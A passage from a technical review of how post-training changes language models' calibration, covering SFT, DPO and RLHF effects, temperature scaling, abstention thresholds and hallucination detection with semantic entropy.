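| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
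| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Training accounts for about five sixths of the increase in ECE, which rose by 0.131 on average without the template and by another 0.027 with it. The Brier score also got worse in every pair, from an average of 0.153 to 0.232, so the gains in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration. Tuned Gemma 3 4B had a Brier score of 0.416, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving a probability of 0.5. The tuned models were also worse calibrated when the researchers asked them for their confidence instead of reading it from the answer's probability.

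In each family, ECE rose at most about half as much for the larger model as for the smaller one. A simpler explanation than scale protecting calibration is that larger models make fewer errors, since the ECE of a model that is overconfident throughout cannot exceed its error rate. Dividing the ECE measured with the template by the error rate gives 0.54 and 0.53 for the two Llama models, 0.89 and 0.82 for Qwen, and about 1 and 0.96 for Gemma, whose two models were close to certain of almost every answer. This ratio varies little with size but a lot between families, which suggests that the developers' training recipes explain more of the variation than scale does.

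These ratios assume that the ECE covers only the chosen answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe it as covering all four options, but the reported value of 0.42 does not fit that description. At 58% accuracy, a model that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of about 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over the chosen answers.

The sample also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the paper's eighteen accuracy figures are multiples of 1/285, and MMLU's development set has 285 questions, five per subject. If the experiment used that set, each accuracy has a standard error of two to three percentage points, so a gain of one or two points could be chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of a few hundredths on so few questions, so most of the base models may be better calibrated than their ECEs in the table suggest. The increases in ECE for Qwen3 4B and both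 Gemma models are much too large to be chance. The increase for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.057 to 0.109, is less certain.

### Open-ended questions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds when models answer in their own words, as they do in most ordinary use, instead of choosing a letter in a multiple-choice question. They ran more than 650 evaluations of base and tuned Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Every prompt contained five examples. They estimated semantic confidence from 50 sampled answers per question and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

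Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. The more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the others. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Among the overconfident ones, calibration error was related to accuracy only because it can't exceed the error rate. A new tuned model can therefore have a lower ECE than its predecessor just because it makes fewer mistakes.

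Other researchers have found that larger base models are better calibrated. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested Pythia, a family of eight base models trained on the same data in the same order. All eight scored only slightly above chance on MMLU, yet ECE fell steadily from the smallest model (70 million parameters) to the largest (12 billion). He and colleagues also found that base models were best calibrated when they were large and had examples in the prompt. Differences in how calibration was measured probably explain some of this disagreement. Small models may struggle with the unfamiliar format of answering with a bare letter, whereas the sampling method ignores how a model phrases its answer.

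Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident, the reverse of their usual error. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's confidence in the most common answer is 0.6, and that answer is right. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 1 and the gap is about 0.4. Tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder mathematics problems. The direction of the error therefore depends on question difficulty and whether the model reasons first, as well as on post-training.

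This agrees with the theory's condition that a model must be able to predict its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested that condition more directly on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged, to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Across 15 combinations of model and answer style, calibration was poor where the adapter predicted badly, which was in the chain-of-thought settings and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The result could have contradicted the theory but supported it, though it is a correlation from one model family and one set of questions.

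### Which stage of training does the damage

Zhu and colleagues attribute worse calibration to instruction tuning, their term for SFT on instructions. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA 7B and measured its ECE on next-token prediction, on recalling names in Wikipedia text, and on MMLU. SFT generally made calibration worse. They then applied RLHF to one of the fine-tuned models for three epochs, or passes through the data, and found no significant further harm to calibration.

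Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They compared Mistral 7B with two versions of Zephyr, a chat model built on it. Zephyr stayed fairly well calibrated with SFT alone but was significantly miscalibrated with SFT and DPO. In their 2025 paper, Xiao and colleagues followed a version of Llama 3.1 8B through the same two stages and found it significantly overconfident after DPO.

The Allen Institute for AI releases a copy of Olmo 2 after each training stage, and the calibration of these copies gives some support to both sides. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. Each reward-based stage made calibration worse, as Nakkiran and colleagues would expect. But those two stages together added only 0.049 to ECE. If the base model was close to calibrated on these questions, SFT added about three times as much.

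The choice of metric does not explain the disagreement well. He et al. also tracked the Mistral-to-Zephyr sequence, but they used the probabilities of answer letters on MMLU instead of sampled answers. Confidence stayed flat during SFT and rose sharply during DPO, so two quite different measures agree about this model. They also applied their measure to AlpacaFarm, a set of models built from Llama 1 7B with SFT and then PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF. Confidence rose during both stages. SFT therefore did harm in only one of the two recipes, even though the questions and the metric were the same.

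The fine-tuning data are a better explanation. Zhu and colleagues compared two datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant, cut to the same size. An OpenAI model had generated Alpaca from 175 tasks written by people, while thousands of volunteers had written the conversations in OpenAssistant. Alpaca harmed calibration more. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than before fine-tuning, though its calibration worsened in later epochs. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's examples are too much alike, and its responses do cluster more tightly when mapped by meaning. Synthetic text alone is probably not the problem, because Zephyr's SFT data were also synthetic, with about 200,000 dialogues generated by ChatGPT.

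Repeating training data may affect calibration as much as the data's variety does. In almost all of Zhu and colleagues' SFT runs, calibration got worse with more epochs. When a model makes several passes over a small dataset, training can continue after its predictions on unseen text stop improving. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute overconfidence in image classifiers to the same overtraining, which could reconcile their theory with an SFT run that worsens calibration.

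In an experiment by He and colleagues, SFT caused overconfidence. They fine-tuned Llama 1 13B to judge whether two questions were duplicates, answering "(A)" or "(B)", and varied which tokens counted towards the loss. When only the bracket counted, the model learned the format, and its ECE on MMLU without examples in the prompt was close to the base model's with examples. When the letter counted, the model became overconfident on MMLU, although the training task was unrelated to MMLU's subjects. Each training example had one right letter, so the model learned to put nearly all its probability on one letter, and this carried over to questions it could not answer as reliably. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model is calibrated just because it was trained without a reward.

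Zhu and colleagues' evidence that RLHF does little harm to calibration is weaker than their evidence about SFT. They used LoRA for the RLHF run to save computing power. In their own SFT experiments, models trained with LoRA were better calibrated than fully fine-tuned ones, and their ECE often changed by only about 0.001 as training continued. RLHF may have barely changed calibration because LoRA limited how much the model could change, so a run that updated all the weights would be a fairer test. The reward model was also trained on rankings by GPT-4 rather than people, so it may not have had the same biases as one trained on human preferences.

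*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison of training methods. It trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLVR. SFT reduced calibration error and raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The paper concludes that SFT yields well-calibrated confidence while DPO and reinforcement learning cause overconfidence, and it proposes another round of SFT after reinforcement learning to correct this. However, the starting model had already been through post-training. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can improve a tuned model's calibration, but it doesn't show that a first round of SFT leaves a base model's calibration intact.

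The training recipe therefore explains more of the dispute than the metric does. SFT can do no damage or a great deal, depending on how varied the data are and probably on how often training repeats them. Preference tuning looks more consistently harmful, since it raised confidence or ECE in Zephyr, AlpacaFarm and Olmo 2. Different models also lost answer diversity at different stages. To settle the question, researchers could fine-tune one base model on several SFT datasets, apply both DPO and PPO to each result without LoRA, and measure calibration after every stage with both answer letters and sampled answers. Until then, operators have to test each model, because the names of its training stages don't reliably predict its calibration.

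### Exceptions

In *SuperHF*, a 2023 paper about a supervised alternative to RLHF, the RLHF runs that started from LLaMA did not show the loss of calibration that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. This result and that of Zhu and colleagues suggest that RLHF does not always harm calibration. But both results come from early LLaMA models, and Zhu and colleagues trained with LoRA, so they are weak evidence about the longer and more varied post-training of current models.

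Chat models also did better than base models on some tasks in a study of numeric contexts, which tests whether a model's probabilities match odds given in the prompt. If a prompt describes drawing from a bag with three red marbles and one blue one, the model should give "red" a probability of 0.75. The prompt contains all the information needed, so a model could do well on this test and still be overconfident in its answers about history or medicine. Chat models may do better because they put more of their probability on the listed options, while a base model may give some to other continuations.

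He and colleagues found a similar advantage on ordinary multiple-choice questions. On some tasks without worked examples, the tuned model had a lower ECE than its base model because the base model was underconfident. Adding examples improved the base model's calibration, but a tuned model that had looked well calibrated did not always stay so. Its calibration got worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. The tasks where the tuned model had a lower ECE are real exceptions for an operator who uses the base model without examples, but they are not good evidence that tuning improved the probabilities of the answers themselves.

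### What the comparisons leave open about closed models

Outside researchers can make these comparisons only when a developer releases both versions of a model. Only OpenAI could compare the two versions of GPT-4. Its report says that RLHF used extra rewards from GPT-4 classifiers, for example for refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI added targeted SFT data, but it gives no further details of the training method or the data. The plot shows the combined effect of all this training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from human preferences, the safety rewards or SFT.

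Outsiders can still measure a closed model's calibration by repeatedly asking it questions with known answers and counting how often its answers agree. But without the base model, they cannot tell how much of the calibration error post-training caused. They also cannot use methods such as BaseCal, which uses the base model to estimate confidence in the tuned model's answers.

The open pairs are a limited guide to the closed models. The largest have about 70 billion parameters, and most of the tests ask for an immediate answer. Many closed models reason at length first, and in Nakkiran and colleagues' mathematics tests, reasoning could turn overconfidence into underconfidence. It is therefore risky to assume the size of the closed models' error, or even its direction.

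Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense expect standard training to keep degrading calibration as long as developers do not treat it as a main evaluation criterion. They also point out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. Developers of closed models face these incentives too, so overconfidence is the more likely fault when those models answer directly. But a developer that tracked calibration internally could correct overconfidence during training, and customers would have no plot of calibration before and after tuning to show whether it had done so.

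## What the tuned probabilities still tell, and how far they can be repaired

Post-training may damage a model's calibration but leave its ranking of answers intact. If so, an operator with some labelled questions can choose a new threshold or rescale the probabilities. Most chat models keep some of this ranking, though a few recent ones may have lost much of it. Rescaling works well on questions like those used to fit it and less reliably on others.

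### Overconfident models that still rank their answers

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, ran the first broad test of this. They gave 14 chat models about 600,000 multiple-choice prompts drawn from five datasets and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is not statistically significant). But the more accurate models' probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, which had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, barely better than guessing, to about 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo.

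The second correlation (0.83) is much better evidence than the first (−0.21). With only 14 models, the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.36, so more accurate models may well be better calibrated. The same calculation for the second gives a range of 0.53 to 0.94. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because several of the models come from the same families.

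Models with similar accuracy can also have different AUROCs. Mixtral 8x7B, SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo all got between 67% and 69% of the questions right, but their AUROCs were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.76. AUROC varied by dataset too. On WinoGrande, which asks whom or what a pronoun refers to, the average was only 0.58, although the models were about as accurate there as on the other datasets.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty but does not erase it. But they tested no base models, so their results don't show how much of that information was lost in tuning.

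The researchers also tried using the ranking to decide when the model should abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1 or 2 points. A calibrated model should answer when its confidence is above 1/2 in the first case and above 2/3 in the second, because the expected gain and loss cancel at those thresholds. An overconfident model needs a higher threshold, so they chose the one that scored best on 20 random labelled questions.

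With the 2-point penalty, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 60.0 to 65.2 out of 100, Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 1.7 to 27.0. With the 1-point penalty, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.3 points and Llama 3 70B gained nothing. The weakest models improved most, but Falcon 7B's rise from −112.9 to −2.7 still left it below the 0 it could have scored by never answering. Twenty labelled questions worked almost as well as half the question set, while ten worked much worse.

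### Ranking questions and ranking answers

These AUROCs compare answers to different questions. A model could score well just by being less certain on hard questions, even if its certainty were no higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten have a certainty of 1. One response to the second is right, and all ten have a certainty of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question.

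The study tested how well certainty ranks questions by difficulty and how well it ranks responses to the same question. It used five reasoning models, with questions from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. It averaged certainty over each whole response and computed it in four ways, including entropy and the log probability of the most likely token. For every model and measure, certainty was better at ranking questions than at ranking responses to the same question. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, its ranking of responses was close to chance.

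This does little harm to an abstention rule, which only determines whether to release one answer, but it is a serious problem for a tool that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest certainty.

Averaging over a whole response also mixes in information unrelated to correctness. Digits, mathematical symbols and formatting had higher certainty than ordinary words in all five models, so a response with more equations can score higher whether or not it is right. Zhou and colleagues found that information about a question's difficulty appears early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness is concentrated near the end. They used the early tokens to decide how many responses to generate and the late ones to weight the votes among them. This method used 82% fewer tokens than generating a fixed 256 responses per question, and accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.5%.

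Sequence probability still ranks a tuned model's short free-form answers, though less well when a question has several right answers, as the earlier comparison showed. Long answers are harder to score. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* tested a method that multiplies together the confidence of every token in an answer, and the scores for long answers were near zero whether the answers were right or wrong. This is largely because the product shrinks as an answer gets longer, and responses on the hardest dataset averaged about 2,400 tokens.

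### Probabilities that barely vary

The same paper has less encouraging results for multiple-choice questions. It compared base, instruct and reasoning models on four datasets and found that, on almost every question, many of the instruct models put nearly all their probability on one letter. Mistral's instruct models were an exception. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning and then gave it nearly all the probability, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models considered several options and kept a wider spread of probabilities. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

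Near-constant scores alone don't show that the ranking is lost, although *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* argues that such a collapse destroys it and that rescaling therefore cannot help. Suppose a model gives its answers to two yes-or-no questions probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999. Rescaling with a temperature of 5 turns these into 0.80 and 0.86, which a tool could easily tell apart. The difference might still be noise, but checking that requires a measure of ranking such as AUROC, which the paper doesn't use as a criterion.

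Rounding during storage can also erase a difference that the model produced. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds both of these probabilities to 1 but keeps their logarithms distinct. Developers should therefore compute AUROC from log probabilities before giving up on a model's scores.

Recent models can also have a large calibration error and still produce a useful ranking. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the model Microsoft-Decision-1 had an ECE of 0.331 but an AUROC of 0.811.

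### Rescaling with one temperature

Temperature scaling divides every raw score z by the same positive number T before the softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The usual method chooses the T that minimizes the cross-entropy loss on a set of labelled questions. Dividing the scores by a positive T does not change their order, so the model's top answers and its accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling with this property. They also show that temperature scaling needs only the probabilities, because raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result. An operator can therefore use it when a provider shows the log probabilities of all the options but not the raw scores.

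Temperature scaling can still change how questions rank by the probability of their top answers. Suppose a model gives its top answer to one question a probability of 0.80 and splits the rest evenly among three other options. On another question, it gives its top answer 0.78 and nearly all the rest to one other option. At a temperature of 2.5, the first top answer falls to 0.47 and the second to about 0.60. An operator who adds temperature scaling to an abstention rule should therefore choose the threshold after scaling.

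Fitting T is easy unless the model makes no errors on the labelled set. In that case the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the corrected model becomes certain of every answer. This is a risk with small samples, since a model that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no errors on 20 questions. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting T fall below 1, so that the correction can't make the model more confident than it was.

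Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling on models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. This would happen if RLHF had sharpened the base model's probabilities by about the same factor everywhere, as in the invented case where the reward tracks likelihood. The researchers called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature scaling could not repair.

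### Whether a temperature carries over to other questions

Tan, Yang and colleagues (*BaseCal*, 2026) fitted a temperature for the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B on each of four sets of free-form questions, then tested it on the others. On average, ECE was 0.089 higher on the new questions than on those used for fitting. They attribute this to differences in accuracy between the datasets. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.95 on two datasets but is right 70% of the time on one and 40% on the other. A temperature fitted on the first would lower its confidence to about 0.70 on both, leaving a gap of 0.30 between confidence and accuracy on the second.

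The 0.089 is the average increase in ECE from using a borrowed temperature instead of one fitted on the same dataset. Without correction, the model's ECE averaged 0.38 over the four datasets, and with a temperature fitted on each it averaged 0.06. Adding 0.089 gives about 0.15, so a borrowed temperature still removed more than half of the error on average. It may have made calibration worse in some cases, because the uncorrected ECE was 0.53 on one dataset and 0.17 on another, and a temperature that suits the first could easily overcorrect the second.

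Other tests suggest that temperatures work much better when they are fitted on questions similar to those they are used on. Xiao and colleagues (2025) fitted temperatures on three multiple-choice datasets and tested them on a fourth, ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. ECE fell for all four of their models, although for Olmo 2 it fell only from 0.133 to 0.116. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, used the same four models but fitted the temperatures on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions with free-text answers. Calibration on multiple-choice questions then got worse for two of the models, including Llama 3.1, whose ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251. When they fitted the temperatures on multiple-choice questions instead, all four ECEs were below 0.06.

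*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rescaling helped on a new domain for Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not clearly for Llama 3.1. When labels are scarce, it recommends Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve to the confidence score.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that refitting the temperature for every model and dataset is a normal part of adapting a model to a domain. This is reasonable for a tool that answers one kind of question, such as a medical exam tutor, but a general assistant gets all kinds of questions, and its operator often can't tell in advance which temperature each one needs.

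### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues repair the model itself by training it further. Their objective combines ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the right letters of multiple-choice questions with a penalty for miscalibration. To set the penalty, the algorithm sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and uses that accuracy as the target probability for the model's top answer. If the model is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is about 0.9, the penalty pulls that confidence towards 0.6.

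"Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models" divides models into two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. Below that accuracy, in the calibratable regime, a model can reach an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero without losing accuracy, while above it, in the non-calibratable regime, some calibration error is unavoidable. The paper places preference-tuned models in the calibratable regime. Adding a penalty on ECE made little difference there, so the main results for these models come from supervised fine-tuning alone.

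The boundary between the calibratable and non-calibratable regimes is hard to interpret. An operator could replace each confidence level with the accuracy measured at that level, which would reduce expected calibration error (ECE) to about zero without changing any answers. Because this works at any accuracy, the non-calibratable regime can only describe a limit on fine-tuning, not on calibration in general. Xiao and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to determine the boundary for a given architecture.

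With 3,000 labelled questions, fine-tuning reduced ECE to between 0.02 and 0.07 on held-out questions from the same datasets. The results of Jin and colleagues for the same models and method look very different:

| Model | ECE before repair (2025 paper) | Temperature scaling (2025 paper) | Fine-tuning (2025 paper) | Temperature scaling (Jin and colleagues) | Fine-tuning (Jin and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
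| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.241 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.239 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.237 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.245 |

Fine-tuning beat temperature scaling for every model in the first paper and lost to it for every model in the second. Four of the second paper's five authors also worked on the first, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is heavier fine-tuning in the second paper, where it raised accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, compared with 1 to 4 points in the first. According to the first paper, too much fine-tuning brings calibration error back. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning works only when done carefully, and an operator needs held-out questions to know when to stop.

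In the first paper, the repair did not reduce accuracy or clearly harm the models' general answers. When GPT-4 compared answers from the repaired and original models, it rated the repaired version better in 46% to 62% of cases, depending on the model.

A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions and keeps the calibration penalty. It raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. On ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, so much of the gain was probably specific to the training datasets.

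Fine-tuning on free-form questions transferred poorly when Jin and colleagues trained the models on one set of factual questions and tested them on another. Even with the best setting for each model, average calibration error was 0.111, compared with 0.085 for the unrepaired models. Their proposed method, which instead trains a model to keep its probabilities more spread out, reduced the error to 0.067. But on multiple-choice questions with matching labels, plain temperature scaling gave a lower calibration error than their method for all four models.

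### What a new threshold can save

A tool that needs only a ranking, such as an abstention rule or a hallucination detector that reads answer probabilities, can work without these repairs. Its operator can choose a new threshold whenever the model changes.

Twenty labelled questions may be enough to improve the average score, as they were for Plaut and colleagues, but they can't establish a low error rate. If an operator checks 20 released answers and all are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The operator would need 29 released answers without an error to support a limit of 10%, and 299 to support a limit of 1%. The questions must be new, because a threshold looks better than it is on the questions used to choose it. They must also resemble the questions the tool will receive, because a threshold, like a temperature, depends on how the score relates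 to accuracy.

A threshold copied from another model can be too strict as well as too lenient. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was underconfident. A threshold of 0.90 held back 37 of its answers to Spanish exam questions, only three of which were wrong. Many of Luna's probabilities fell exactly on the edges of bins, so they may be confidences the model wrote out rather than token probabilities, but a fixed threshold has the same problem with either kind of score.

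Perplexity filters are easier to refit because doing so doesn't require labelled answers. The operator can score a sample of ordinary prompts with the new model, set the limit so that the filter blocks an acceptable share of them, and then check that it still catches known attacks. Refitting a guard model requires prompts labelled safe or unsafe, including enough unsafe ones to estimate how many it misses.

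A new threshold is not enough if an operator reads the tool's score as a risk. That score needs a temperature or a Platt curve fitted on labelled cases from the same task. Neither a threshold nor a temperature will help a tool pick the best of several answers to one question if its scores rank those answers no better than chance.

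## Tests of hallucination detectors

Changing the threshold cannot help a hallucination detector that gives wrong answers the same scores as right ones. Detectors that compare several samples have this problem when a model repeats the same mistake across samples. Post-training can make such repetition more common, but a model can also repeat mistakes it learned before any tuning.

### Entropy over tokens and over meanings

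Detectors based on token entropy need only one answer, so they take almost no compute to run. But their scores also rise when a model spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer.

Semantic entropy tries to measure only uncertainty about meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in four steps:

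1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Use a language model to check which answers imply one another.
3. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

Here p(C) is the probability of meaning C, which the simplest version estimates as the share of samples with that meaning. Suppose six of ten samples share one meaning, three share a second, and one has a third. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats. Ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30. If all ten samples repeat one wrong answer, the entropy is 0, the same as for a model that is certain and right, so it can't be used to detect the error.

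Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. Llama 2 Chat gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The procedure treated these as different meanings because the year does not imply the day, so the entropy was high even though the answers agreed.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. All the models were tuned, so tuning does not always make sampling useless. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it is not suited to detecting consistent errors that a model learned from its training data.

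### Ten samples before and after tuning

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version and found that the chat model's output was less varied. Its token entropy was lower, and its 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was" fell into distinct clusters, while the base model's were scattered. The study was about creativity and did not test either measure as a hallucination detector.

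*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) connected the loss of variety to hallucination detection. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 40 tokens per answer, and counted the distinct meanings among each set of ten.

| Model | Training | Questions with one meaning | Average meanings per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
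| Qwen3-14B | Tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Tuned | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr 7B | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3 8B | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3 8B | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The change in Qwen3-14B is far too large to be due to chance. The other tuned models repeated themselves much less, and Tulu 3 almost never did, so an operator can't assume that a tuned model has this problem.

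Liu identifies DPO as the main cause, but the evidence is thin. In the Zephyr sequence, DPO raised the number of questions whose answers all had the same meaning from three to eight out of 200. The average number of meanings per question fell by about as much during SFT (0.65) as during DPO (0.62). In Tulu 3, this average fell during SFT and then partly recovered. Qwen3-14B showed by far the largest effect, but there is no public copy of the model from between SFT and the later stages, so outsiders can't tell which stage was responsible.

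For 40% of the full set of 790 questions, all the sampled answers from the tuned Qwen3-14B had the same meaning. Semantic entropy gives each of these questions a score of zero, so every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is necessarily 0.500. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions, which is a weak signal. Where the samples had more than one meaning, the two methods were close, at 0.587 for token entropy and 0.572 for semantic entropy.

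Token entropy also performed poorly on TruthfulQA as a whole, with an AUROC of 0.52 in one experiment and 0.599 in another. The second experiment used a small language model to judge the answers, and its judgments matched labels based on the benchmark's reference answers 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.487 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect). Errors in the labels affect the AUROCs but not the counts of meanings, which need no labels.

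### The effect of the grouping method

The counts also depend on how answers are grouped by meaning. The main method compares pairs of adjacent characters and merges two answers if they share at least 40% of all the pairs that occur in either. This rule gives the same meaning to "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which share about 67%. When Liu regrouped the tuned Qwen3 answers with entailment models, as Farquhar and colleagues do, only 6% to 9% of the questions had answers that all shared one meaning. Grouping by text embeddings, which represent each answer as a list of numbers, gave about 72%.

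This objection affects the percentages more than the contrast between the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, because the same rule applied to both versions. But semantic entropy based on entailment had an AUROC of only about 0.51 on these questions. More than 90% of the questions had at least two groups of answers, so repeated answers can't be the main reason for that score. The entailment models may have split paraphrases into separate meanings, or the labels may have been too noisy. TruthfulQA is also a hard test for any measure of uncertainty, because its questions tend to elicit confident misconceptions.

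Allowing longer answers also lowered the share of questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning. In a test on 50 questions, it fell from 32% with a limit of 40 tokens to 8% with a limit of 200. Part of this fall occurred only because longer texts share a smaller proportion of their character pairs. Raising the sampling temperature helped less. In another test on 50 questions, 38% still had answers with a single meaning at a temperature of 1.5.

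In Zephyr, average token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 0.776 nats in the DPO model, or 66% of its original value, while average semantic entropy fell to 87%. These results do not fit well with Liu's argument that tuning suppresses variation between answers while leaving much of the token entropy intact. In Qwen3-14B, semantic entropy fell to 39% of its original value, but the study has no base-model figure for token entropy.

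The study also does not test whether semantic entropy detected errors in the base models. They averaged 9.26 meanings in ten samples, which puts most questions near the maximum entropy and makes the score no more useful than one that is nearly always zero. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are semantically calibrated, which suggests that the variety in their answers does carry information, at least when the prompt includes worked examples. A direct test would compare the AUROC of semantic entropy in a base model and its tuned version.

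Liu, an independent researcher working alone, used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits. Both versions of Qwen3-14B were compressed the same way, so compression does not explain the difference between them. The study is good evidence that one widely used model gives much less varied short answers after tuning, but weaker evidence of how much worse detection becomes.

On GSM8K, the same model's token entropy did much better, with an AUROC of 0.724. But response length alone scored 0.849, and adding entropy barely improved on that. An operator who tests a detector on mathematics should therefore first compare it with response length.

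### Training a model to vary its answers

If repetition hides errors, training a model to vary its answers should expose some of them. Li, Dai and Li (2026) tested this idea in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*. In a pilot study, they had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each question in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, ten times. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten answers were identical.

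They then fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen instruct models in two ways. In the SFT version, each question came with several rewordings of the right answer. In the DPO version, the model learned to prefer a list of varied wordings to a list of near copies. Both versions reward variety in wording, not in facts. Averaging their results over three models and three question sets gives the following AUROCs for semantic entropy:

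| Further training | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.712 |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.736 |
| SFT on varied answers | 0.749 |
| DPO for varied answers | 0.746 |
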